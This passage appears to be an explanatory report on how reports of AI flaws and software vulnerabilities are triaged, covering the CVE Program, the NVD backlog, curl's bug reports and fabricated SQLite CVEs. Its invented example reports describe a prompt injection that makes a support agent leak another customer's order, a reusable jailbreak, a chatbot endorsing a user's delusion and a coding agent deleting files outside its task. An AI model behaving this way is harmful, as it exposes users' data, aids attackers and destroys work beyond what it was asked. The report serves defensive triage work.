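# Triaging Reports of AI Model Flaws When They Outnumber the Analysts

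## What a flaw report is, and how a review queue fills up

An AI flaw report describes how an AI system misbehaved, or how an outsider could make it misbehave. It may come from a security researcher, an academic, a company that builds on the model or an ordinary user. It may go to a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding faults), a safety mailbox, a public database of AI incidents or a government agency. Somebody there has to read it, check whether the problem is real, judge how bad it is and choose what to do. Triage means deciding whether and how soon each report gets this attention.

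Ordinary software already attracts more reports than reviewers can read. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) attributes the change to a wave of invalid AI-generated submissions, more than the reviewers could handle. Google has promised an update in early 2027 and is sending researchers to its other programmes in the meantime.

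Two months earlier the CVE Program (2026), which catalogues publicly known software vulnerabilities, had held an online forum on AI-assisted bug finding. Some participants were getting at least ten times as many reports as before. They said the main bottleneck was triage, which involves validating claims, removing duplicates and deciding what matters. The forum's poll was informal, and about half of those who answered worked in report intake, so it probably overrepresents the people under most pressure. A minority had noticed no meaningful change. But *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of severity scoring by language models, also says that triage on bug bounty platforms has become "a throughput problem".

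*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day trial at the DEF CON hacking conference, where 495 participants produced 200 reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The review panel found that each report needed "a mini-peer review", because it made an argument about how the model behaves in general. The length of a review queue also depends partly on what the programme pays for. To keep people interested, the panel began paying $50 for a single striking prompt, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, for $50 each. By the end of the first day, the panel had stopped paying for single examples of jailbreaks.

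### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared AI reporting form, uses "flaw" as the broadest term. A flaw is any set of conditions or behaviours that lets an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, even if the policy is unwritten. It need not involve malice or have hurt anyone yet. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened.

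Their definitions of "hazard" and "vulnerability" are identical, "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The only difference is that safety engineers use the first word and security people the second. That is a fair record of usage, but triage needs to separate flaws that involve an attacker from those that don't. An attacker looks for a weakness, uses it repeatedly and changes tactics after a fix, while a fault with no attacker occurs at whatever rate normal use produces. It is therefore better to reserve "vulnerability" for a weakness that someone can exploit to cause harm, and "hazard" for conditions that can lead to an incident without an attack.

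Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define a flaw differently, as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent is what the developer says the model is for, and scope covers the uses the developer supports and the limitations it has already acknowledged. They propose a process called coordinated flaw disclosure, modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities, with an independent panel to settle disputes between finder and developer.

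This gives the reviewer something to check a report against. If the maker of a malware detector promises a false positive rate of 0.001, a reporter can show that the real rate is higher. But when a developer promises little, there are few violations to report. Cattell and colleagues find the documentation for one Mistral model too sparse for the process, and one of their sample scope statements describes a language model with no protections, for which prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) is out of scope. They propose widening the scope whenever some use of a model becomes common, regardless of what the developer wrote. The FLARE-AI definition avoids the problem by counting unwritten policies, but this lets more reports into the queue and leads to more arguments about what the policy was.

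### Why a bad answer is not a software vulnerability

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, this means that secrets leak, data or functions change without permission, or the system stops working. An AI model can cause harm without any of these happening and without anyone breaking in. For example, a hiring model might mark women down, or a chatbot might agree with a user that the neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts. McGregor and colleagues describe a real case in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that a language model had made up. This harmed the lawyers, their clients and the court, although no attacker was involved.

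A second obstacle is that a single bad output does not show how often the flaw occurs. Users expect a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless, and as Cattell and colleagues point out, even thousands of missed emails may change little. A repeatable method for getting past the filter is more useful to report. Some outputs are so bad that a developer would not accept them even once. Most bad answers fall between these extremes, and a reviewer cannot judge how serious they are without knowing how often they occur. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore recommend that reports on model outputs include how often the bad output occurs for relevant prompts.

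NVIDIA, in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, argues that even attacks on a model seldom reveal a vulnerability in it. It considers bias, memorised training data and susceptibility to adversarial prompts to be statistical properties of machine learning in general, so an entry in the vulnerability catalogue would only restate that models have them. In its view, the fixable weakness lies in the application that gave the model too much access or failed to filter its output. NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training to carry a hidden trigger. A working group of the CVE Board has likewise concluded that most issues arise in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves.

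This is a good argument about what belongs in a catalogue of discrete, fixable weaknesses, but someone still has to read the report to learn that the chatbot is endorsing delusions. The CVE rules don't exclude AI, either. They forbid deciding on the type of technology alone, and their definition of a vulnerability also includes a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. The FLARE-AI definition of a flaw is almost the same, but extends "security" to include safety and other unwanted effects.

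Some developers have similarly widened the range of reports they accept. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bug bounty for issues that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Its staff can move reports between the safety and security programmes, so a finder who picks the wrong one need not start again.

### What the CVE system does, and what it leaves open

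A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a public entry for one known vulnerability in software or hardware, with its own identifier so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same fault. Several hundred organisations, called numbering authorities, can assign these identifiers. They include product makers, open-source projects, national response teams and bug bounty firms. The authority with the most appropriate scope, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign one. If a vulnerability is already public and that authority declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a body higher in the hierarchy decides whether the vulnerability is real and, if so, has another authority assign the identifier. The authority that assigns the identifier then publishes a record that names at least one affected product and, where known, the type of weakness. The US National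 Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, has traditionally added standardised product names, weakness types and a severity score. This work is known as enrichment, and the NVD has fallen behind on it. Security teams and the makers of scanning tools use the enriched records to identify affected systems.

The CVE Program aims to assign an identifier to every publicly disclosed vulnerability that meets its criteria, regardless of severity, so an identifier doesn't show a security team what to fix first. Severity is how bad the consequences of a flaw could be. Priority is how soon to deal with it, given its severity, the likelihood of harm, the number of people exposed and the effort involved. Suppose one flaw would let an attacker take full control of a discontinued product that three laboratories still run, offline. Another leaks delivery addresses from an app with ten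 million users, and criminals are already using it. The team should fix the address leak first, even though the other flaw is more severe.

The effort involved can be enough to decide which reports to handle first. At the CVE forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that engineers sometimes take longer to work out whether a vulnerability is exploitable than they would to fix it.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

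If a team receives 120 reports a week and can review 100, its backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 1,040 after a year. If the team reviews reports in order of arrival, one that arrives then will wait a little over ten weeks, and one that arrives a year later will wait twice as long. If the team uses some other order, some reports may never be reviewed. In both cases the team reviews five reports for every six that arrive, so a better order changes only which reports are delayed or never reviewed.

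Hiring helps for a while. If the team raises its capacity to 130 a week at the end of the first year and arrivals stay at 120, the backlog shrinks by 10 a week and is gone in two years. But arrivals may grow. The vulnerability analyst Jerry Gamblin counted 27.9% more new CVEs in the first months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). If the team's arrivals grow at that annual rate from the day of the hiring, they exceed the new capacity after about 17 weeks, when the backlog is still about 950. A year after the hiring, the backlog is about 1,350. Doubling the original capacity, to 200 a week, would keep it above arrivals for about two years.

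A quick first check can help more. McGregor and colleagues reviewed submissions in stages and sent most back at the first stage without a full review. Suppose a quick check takes a tenth of the effort of a full review and settles half the 120 reports. The checks then take as much effort as 12 full reviews, and the other 60 reports each need a full review, so the team uses 72 of the 100 reviews it has capacity for and no queue forms. At ten times the arrivals, though, the quick checks alone would take as much effort as 120 full reviews, which is more than the team can do.

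The calculations also depend on bad reports being quick to spot, which is becoming less true. Several participants in the CVE Program's forum said that obviously bad reports are disappearing and that invalid ones now often look professional. Others found that report quality had recently improved, with better working demonstrations, but most of them still had more work than before.

Gamblin told the forum that none of this is a catastrophe. The catalogue has more entries partly because more organisations are looking for vulnerabilities, and only a small fraction of those published need urgent action. He is probably right about the danger, but a triage team still has to find that small fraction. The count of published CVEs may also understate the load on reviewers, because a finding becomes a published record only after human review, as another speaker, Ben Edwards, pointed out.

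### Five invented reports

Five invented reports make it possible to compare the schemes for checking, scoring and ordering on the same cases.

| Report | What the reporter describes | Attacker needed? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Text hidden in a web page makes a shop's support agent reveal another customer's order | Yes | Flaw and vulnerability |
| B | A reusable jailbreak unlocks expert-level help with cyberattacks | Yes | Flaw and vulnerability |
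| C | A chatbot endorses a user's delusion in about 1 in 500 long conversations | No | Flaw and hazard; an incident when someone comes to harm |
| D | A coding agent deletes files outside its task in about 1 in 20,000 runs | No | Flaw and hazard; an incident when a user loses files |
| E | A detailed and alarming account of data theft, which nobody can reproduce | Yes, if true | Unknown; if true, an incident |

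Report A is a prompt injection, and the closest of the five to a traditional vulnerability. By NVIDIA's reasoning, the fault lies in the shop's application, because it lets an agent that reads untrusted web pages also read other people's orders. OpenAI accepts this kind of report about its own agents if the injection works at least half the time.

Report B is harder to classify as a vulnerability. It clearly involves a possible attacker, but the CVE Program advises its numbering authorities not to count a bypass of an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability, and many people would describe a model's safeguards that way. OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of its public safety bounty and runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms instead.

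In Report C, a single transcript proves little, and the rate is useful only alongside the amount of use. At a million long conversations a week, a rate of 1 in 500 means 2,000 endorsed delusions a week. OpenAI might consider such a report case by case if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix, but the second condition is hard to meet because changing the behaviour may require retraining. The flaw in Report D is rarer, at 50 cases per million runs, but each case may destroy somebody's work. Losing files damages integrity and availability, so D is closer to the CVE definition than C is, although nobody is exploiting anything. OpenAI's bounty covers harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material.

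Report E could be a fabrication, or it could be a true account of a version that the developer has since changed. Cattell and colleagues note that users of hosted models usually cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it. An analyst who spends a week trying to reproduce the flaw in Report E reviews nothing else that week.

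## How the National Vulnerability Database fell behind

NIST's analysts, who are contractors, generally kept up with new CVEs until February 2024, then fell behind and never caught up. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. The case is unusually well documented because government inspectors examined it.

### What enrichment involves

A new CVE record reaches the NVD within about an hour of publication. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, an analyst then reads the references supplied with the record, tags them by type and searches the web for other public information. The analyst picks a weakness type from a standard list and, if the record has no severity score, adds one using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The analyst then adds an applicability statement, a machine-readable description of the affected products, versions and configurations.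 A second team member checks the result before it is published.

The applicability statement takes the longest. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) estimated that these statements and the severity scores took up 80% of enrichment time, with the statements alone taking more than half. The statements rely on a dictionary of standard product names that only NIST maintains. Outside companies had to email their additions, and analysts entered each one by hand. The cybersecurity agency CISA, which began its own enrichment programme in May 2024, stopped writing applicability statements that December, partly because they took so long.

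Users would also find these statements hard to replace, because scanning tools match them against a list of what a company has installed. If a CVE lacks one, the company may never learn that the CVE affects it.

### The lapse of February 2024

The immediate cause of the backlog was a lapsed contract. NIST relied on one contractor for nearly all enrichment, under an arrangement open only to small businesses. A larger company bought that contractor in January 2021, which made it ineligible for renewal. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022, according to the Inspector General, but had no replacement ready when the contract lapsed. Money was also short because CISA, which had provided nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year, about half the NVD's funding, did not renew its support for 2024.

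Enrichment of new entries almost stopped. The Record's *Amid funding cuts, backlog of unanalyzed vulnerabilities in gov't database is growing* reported that, by the security company VulnCheck's count, more than 90% of the 12,720 vulnerabilities added since 12 February 2024 had not been analyzed.

NIST awarded a new contract in May 2024 and expected to clear the backlog by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. In a November update on its *National Vulnerability Database* page, NIST called that estimate "optimistic". It now had a full team, but said its systems could not efficiently import the data that other organisations were supplying on the backlogged CVEs.

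The Inspector General calculated that to meet the target, NIST needed to process about 6,200 CVEs a month, counting new arrivals and the backlog of about 13,000 at the beginning of June. But NIST had never processed more than 5,000 in a month. By the end of 2025, the backlog was over 27,000.

NIST and the Inspector General disagree about how much of this was bad management. The Inspector General blames the lack of a strategic plan and says the responsible division chief was unwilling to ask for more money. NIST's lawyers point to the surge in CVEs and reply that the division did ask, and that NIST's laboratory budget had shrunk by about $20 million. One-off grants of $2.3 million and $2.0 million covered only part of the gap. NIST nevertheless accepted all six of the Inspector General's recommendations.

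By the Inspector General's figures, a fully trained team working only on enrichment could have processed about 5,300 CVEs a month. The 6,200 target implies roughly 2,950 new CVEs a month, so a team processing 5,300 would have cleared the backlog by mid-November 2024, about six weeks late. It could also have kept up in 2025, when about 4,000 CVEs appeared in an average month. But the new analysts were not fully trained until November 2024, and managers also gave them other jobs, such as answering emails. The criticism of NIST's management therefore looks largely fair for 2024 and 2025, although the loss of funding made a late contract harder to fix. The volume in 2026 would have exceeded even the full team's capacity.

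Until March 2025, NIST was also unwilling to use CISA's enrichment to finish records. Its system could not show which organisation had supplied which details, so CISA's work would have looked like NIST's own. The two agencies used the same contractor and duplicated at least 21,000 enrichment tasks between May 2024 and December 2025.

Even the most urgent records were often late. NIST said it prioritized vulnerabilities in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, but it set its analysts no deadline. The Inspector General chose one weekday as a reasonable limit and found that NIST had missed it for 34% of the 226 catalog entries tested.

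### Deferral, record output and a doubled workload

In April 2025 NIST began labelling older records "Deferred". In *NVD Gives Up*, the security blogger Jericho (2026) recorded the number of deferred records rising from 20,000 to 94,600 in about three weeks. NIST later reclassified these records as "Modified After Enrichment", its label for records that changed after an analyst had finished with them. The deferral therefore mainly spared NIST from analysing old records a second time, and did little to reduce the backlog of new records waiting for a first analysis.

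NIST (2026) reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year. But about 48,000 CVEs appeared that year, so it still fell some 6,000 short. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were almost a third higher than a year earlier.

The number of new CVEs then doubled, with Google counting 5,045 vulnerability disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. In 2025, NIST enriched an average of 3,500 records a month, about a third of August's total.

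*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, and that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning. CVE.ICU had counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the volume to AI-assisted searching. Forecasters had expected far fewer CVEs. In April, Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported Jerry Gamblin's prediction of 70,135 for the year, and in May the Inspector General projected more than 60,000.

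VulnCheck also found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. The average new CVE is therefore no more likely to be exploited than before, but at a constant rate, doubling the number of CVEs still doubles the number exploited.

### The rules of 15 April 2026

Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of CVEs:

- those in the KEV catalog, which it aims to enrich within one business day
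- those in software that the US federal government uses
- those in "critical software", a category that comes from a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity

Software is critical if it has, or directly depends on, a component that meets at least one of five criteria: it runs with elevated privileges or manages them; has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources; controls access to data or industrial equipment; performs a function critical to trust; or operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists some of the resulting categories, including operating systems, web browsers and systems that manage identities and passwords.

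All other CVEs still enter the database, but with the label "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to request enrichment, which it will schedule "as resources allow". NIST admits that such a CVE may matter a great deal to the systems it affects, but argues that it generally poses less risk to systems at large.

NIST also moved its backlog of unenriched CVEs from before March 2026 into the new "Not Scheduled" category. Jericho recorded 32,495 CVEs awaiting analysis on the public dashboard on 14 April and 3,255 the next day. Almost all of the drop came from moving CVEs into that category without enriching them.

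The dashboard then confused people further. Its "Not Scheduled" count fell from 123,755 records on 15 April to 46,788 on 7 May, and Jericho (2026), in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*, asked where the other 76,967 had gone. Most of them had probably been relabeled. NIST had announced that it would move the records deferred in 2025 to "Modified After Enrichment" in batches over two weeks, and the count fell in steps of nearly 20,000. Jericho had left that category out of the comparison. Still, a user watching the dashboard could easily have mistaken the relabeling for finished work.

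Two other changes reduce the work on each record. NIST reanalyses a modified CVE only if it knows that the change materially affects the enrichment data. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. An analyst can still step in if the submitter's score conflicts with the public evidence, and users can ask for a second score.

The Inspector General had recommended that NIST do less scoring, estimating that this would free about $800,000 over two years. Nearly 80% of the CVE Program's participants were already supplying scores. In a consistency test, pairs of the Inspector General's specialists chose identical CVSS ratings for only 8 of 69 vulnerabilities. The test was strict, since two raters can disagree on one component and still reach similar scores. NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and that a colleague checks every score.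 It also said that submitters may be biased, but gave the Inspector General no evidence.

### What the rules cover and what users lost

NIST's announcement does not estimate what share of CVEs the three groups cover. *Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) provides the best available count, based on the CVEs published between 15 April and 15 June. Bos's firm sells an alternative source of enrichment, so it benefits if NIST's coverage looks poor.

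| CVEs published 15 April to 15 June 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All, excluding rejected records | 13,441 | 100% |
| Prioritised for enrichment | 8,342 | 62% |
| Analysed by NIST | 6,759 | 50% |
| Product names from NIST | 6,755 | 50% |
| Severity score from NIST | 2,645 | 20% |

The criteria are broader than headlines about "only highest-risk" CVEs suggested, and may be too broad for NIST's capacity. If 62% of August's 10,740 disclosures qualified, NIST would have had about 6,700 to enrich that month, well above its previous monthly record. Skipping most severity scores gives NIST time to enrich more CVEs, but a backlog could still build up in the priority groups.

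KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted only 324 additions to the KEV catalog in the year up to 27 November. Nearly all the priority work must therefore come from the two groups defined by where the software runs or what it does.

Analysis seems to have become faster. In Bos's figures, the median time to analysis fell from more than ten days in January to under two in June. He points out that the median excludes records still waiting, so the true delay is longer.

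One loss for users is an independent severity score. FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, requires providers to use NIST's score, which four out of five of the new CVEs lacked. Poleg's *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated* shows that the share of CVEs with a NIST score fell from over 90% in early 2024 to about an eighth by mid-2026. He attributes the fall to NIST's output staying roughly constant while the number of published CVEs tripled. NIST's decision to stop duplicating other people's scores must explain some of it too. Most records still carry a score from the submitter.

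The missing product names are probably the worse loss. About half the CVEs in Bos's sample had no product names from NIST, so a scanning tool that relies on them could not match those CVEs to a company's software. This also makes emailing NIST to request enrichment less useful, because a company first has to know that a CVE may affect it.

The Inspector General surveyed signatories of a 2024 open letter complaining about the NVD, and 75% of respondents said they relied on it less than before the backlog. The signatories were already dissatisfied, so they don't represent users in general. Yet 80% of respondents agreed that the NVD provides data they cannot get elsewhere. None of this shows how many attacks succeeded because a record lacked enrichment, which would be much harder to measure.

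Jericho's more basic objection is that NIST cannot know what software the government runs, because many agencies don't know themselves. That is plausible, and he notes that NIST has released no list of the products it covers. His supporting argument is weaker. He treats the 3,255 CVEs awaiting enrichment on 15 April as a ceiling on the number of products NIST considers relevant, and finds it absurdly low. But that figure covers only recent CVEs still in the queue, so it is a poor measure of how many products qualify.

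### The plan to modernise the database

On 12 August 2026, NIST published a request for information with 30 questions about modernising the NVD. NIST considers periodic scanning, fixed priorities and manual repair increasingly inadequate, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026). *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (ANSI, 2026) reports that NIST also asked whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an AI-driven environment. Comments closed on 13 October.

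In one response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek of the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute propose structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem, of which NIST's database is one part. This fits the evidence from 2024, when much of the waste came from poor coordination between NIST and CISA. ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026), published two months before the request, also prioritized coordination between agencies, along with better infrastructure and rebuilding trust.

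NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes the AI tools the agency is already building, including V-etalon, which helps enrich records. It also describes a revision of the standard for product names. Automation could relieve the shortage of analysts, but it may not make severity scores more consistent. When the Inspector General extended its scoring test to an AI model, the results were about as inconsistent as those of its human specialists.

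### What "critical software" would mean for AI models

The NVD's backlog grew even in the year it enriched the most records, and NIST has since had to choose which records to leave unenriched. It chooses based on where the software is used, what the software does and whether attackers have exploited the vulnerability. A severe flaw in an obscure program can therefore go unenriched while a moderate one in a web browser is enriched. These criteria are practical because NIST can often tell which product a CVE affects before anyone has analysed it, whereas a reliable severity score takes work.

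An AI developer could sort its reports in the same way, and most of the federal definition also applies to AI agents. A coding agent that can delete files has privileged access to a computer. A support agent that looks up orders controls access to data, and a model that approves code changes or screens other models' output performs a function critical to trust. The clause about dependencies would matter a lot, since many products may run on one underlying model and share its flaws. A developer that hosts its own model can see much of this use, but one that releases a model for download would often have to rely on the companies that deploy it for this information.

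Of the five invented reports, A (the shop's support agent) and D (the coding agent) would therefore qualify easily.

The federal definition of "critical software" could miss both Report B and Report C because it is based on what software can reach. The jailbroken model in Report B does harm by telling an attacker how to break into someone else's computer, and the chatbot in Report C may have access only to the conversation. An AI version of the definition would therefore need at least two more tests: whether the model could seriously help an attacker if its safeguards failed, and how many people rely on it, especially for personal advice.

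Report E would go to the front or the back of the queue depending on which product it named, whether or not the data theft had happened. NIST can tolerate that weakness more easily than an AI developer can because, apart from the occasional fabricated CVE, its records describe vulnerabilities that a numbering authority has already accepted, while anyone can send a developer a report.

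## Checking whether a report is real before scoring it

Before scoring a report, an analyst has to find out what kind of problem it describes, whether it has enough detail, whether someone has already reported the problem, whether the problem really occurs, and who can fix it.

Most public evidence on how much work it takes to check a report comes from ordinary software. Some of the best comes from curl, a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes openly about the reports it receives. In September 2025, curl was getting three or four a week. Someone on its seven-person security team usually replied within an hour, but assessing a report took from hours to several days, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). In another blog post, Stenberg wrote that three or four people work on each report, for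 between half an hour and three hours each, so a worthless report could take up 12 hours of work.

In his October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg says that higher-quality reports take longer to assess. He also quotes Contrast Security's estimate for an AI scan of one large business application, which cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent 30 minutes on each finding, reviewing them all would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

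### Classification and completeness

FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form, leaves most of the classification to the reporter. The reporter first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the reporter gets directions to the appropriate authorities and cannot continue, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine whether the report is classified as an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard.

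Letting the reporter classify the report takes the analyst almost no effort, but the result is only the reporter's opinion. Report E, which describes a data theft that nobody can reproduce, would arrive as a security incident because the reporter called it one.

The next check is for missing details. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. The number of fields ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on a form from MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE Program. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Most had a field for the model's name but not for details such as its version. Recipients also said they needed to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, but only the forms from Google and the coordinator CERT/CC had a field for this.

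When a report is missing a detail, the analyst has to write to the reporter and wait for a reply, which is impossible if the reporter is anonymous and left no address. But a longer form puts people off reporting. The FLARE-AI form has 6 required fields and up to 30 in all, and reporters see only those that fit their case. Security researchers tried early versions by filing flaws they had already found, which exposed confusing terms and missing options. Nobody has yet measured whether the form makes triage faster.

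A long report can still be incomplete. Stenberg complains in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive. In its disclosure policy, the curl project asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words.

### Reproducing a model flaw

To reproduce a flaw in a model's behaviour, an analyst needs:

- the model, its exact version and any special mode, such as extended reasoning
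- the access channel, meaning the developer's website, its programming interface or another company's product
- the full prompts, with the earlier conversation and any files or web pages the model read
- the number of attempts, and how many of them produced the bad output
- if possible, the time and a session identifier, so that the developer can look up its own logs

The access channel matters because a company that builds on a model can add its own instructions, tools and filters. To reproduce Report A, the analyst needs the shop's agent, or a good copy of it, connected to some test orders, and the model's developer may have neither the agent nor a copy.

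With conventional software, one run is often enough to show whether a bug exists. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so failing to reproduce a flaw is strong evidence against it only if the flaw would appear often. If the injection in Report A works half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of revealing it. But even if Report D is true, there is a 99.5% chance that the coding agent deletes nothing it shouldn't in 100 runs, so "could not reproduce" is almost no evidence against that report.

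Unlike curl's volunteers, developers can automatically replay a prompt hundreds of times. This uses computing time instead of an analyst's time, although a person or another model still has to judge the outputs. Checking whether a file has disappeared is easy, but judging whether a chatbot has endorsed a delusion 40 messages into a conversation is much harder.

### Duplicates and routing

In software, two reports are usually duplicates if they trace back to the same faulty code, and one fix resolves both. Even these duplicates have become a burden. Stenberg noted in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that curl now gets very detailed reports of the same problem because several people run similar AI tools on the same code.

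A flaw in a model can't be traced to a faulty line of code. The jailbreak in Report B might work in three languages and with a hundred different requests, and each version could arrive as a separate report. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that slightly altered prompts could flood a reporting system, and suggested matching reports by meaning instead of exact wording. That would catch paraphrases but miss prompts that look unrelated and work for the same reason. It might also merge similar prompts that get past different safeguards.

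The surest test of whether two reports are duplicates is whether one fix stops both prompts from working, but the analyst learns this only after the fix. Linking suspected duplicates is therefore safer than deleting them, since an analyst can separate linked reports later. Duplicates may also contain useful evidence. If 300 users send transcripts like the one in Report C, an engineer has one problem to fix, but the transcripts help show how widespread it is.

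One flaw can also affect many developers, because an attack that works on one model will often work on others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the finder has to tell each developer separately. Filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

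FLARE-AI is meant to replace those dozen forms with one. It turns the answers into a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the affected model and the type of flaw. The reporter then chooses among them. When it launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

If a system for sending one report to many developers works as planned, it will spread bad reports as easily as good ones. A reporter could send Report E to a dozen developers, and a dozen analysts would then try and fail to reproduce it. The system would save reporters work, but recipients will benefit only if they share what they find, so that a failed check at one company can save work at the next.

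### Invented vulnerabilities in SQLite

In July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 security advisories, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database engine. Several received CVE identifiers, and the US National Vulnerability Database listed some as critical. The security company JFrog checked the advisories and found that 54 were invented and one described a real bug (Berger, 2026, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*).

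Berger closely examined six of the SQLite entries, which had scores from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10. One cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines. Two named functions that did not yet exist in the version concerned. Another credited the fix to a release in which the relevant file had not changed. Berger also ran the sample attacks on fresh copies of SQLite, using a tool that detects memory errors, and none caused a crash.

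A knowledgeable reader could dismiss these reports quickly. Nair (2026) opened an entry for one of them on Red Hat's bug tracker, and less than five hours later Petr Khartskhaev called it "completely bogus". But no step in the CVE process requires anyone to reproduce a bug. Red Hat gave another of the six a score of 10.0 and then lowered it to 7.6, although the flaw did not exist.

Withdrawing a record can take more proof than creating one. A user on the SQLite User Forum (2026) complained that MITRE accepts CVEs from anyone without validation but demands validation before removing one. According to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026), MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis. If so, it may also have rejected the report of the one real bug.

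JFrog also cited an AI-text detector that rated the advisories as machine-written. This is now a poor test of whether a report is real. Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of reports curl received in the months before October 2026 involved AI to some extent, and most were accurate. The missing functions and impossible line numbers are much better evidence.

An AI developer that hosts its model and keeps logs can check whether a reported conversation took place, although it can't expose a false account of the model's behavior by looking up a line of code. A session identifier is therefore one of the most valuable things a reporter can supply, but FLARE-AI makes it optional. The developer can't check the logs this way if someone downloaded the model and ran it privately.

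### What happened at curl

Fabricated reports also led Stenberg to end curl's bug bounty on 1 February 2026, after the project received a large number of junk reports in 2025 and early 2026. He had already tried making reporters declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it.

In March, curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne without offering rewards. Junk reports had almost disappeared, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Around 15 or 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same as before the AI flood. AI tools were also getting better, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from ending the payments. Ending the payments didn't reduce the number of reports for long.

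The project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, as *curl summer of bliss* (2026) had announced. Stenberg feared an avalanche when it reopened in August, but he wrote in his weekly report of 8 August that only seven reports had arrived in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. But by his weekly report of 24 October, about ten new reports were arriving each day.

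Since 26 October, curl has told reporters to file low- and medium-severity problems in public, where anyone can help to assess them. Only high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the lesser flaws. He thinks reporters are unlikely to publish a serious flaw by mistake, because they almost never understate a problem. Over the last few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below "high".

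Each public report starts with an "assess" tag. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that the team later replaces the tag with a severity level or "none", and will reconsider a "none" if somebody makes a convincing case. Until the team replaces the tag, the report has no severity, so nobody can mistake the reporter's claim for the team's judgement.

In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

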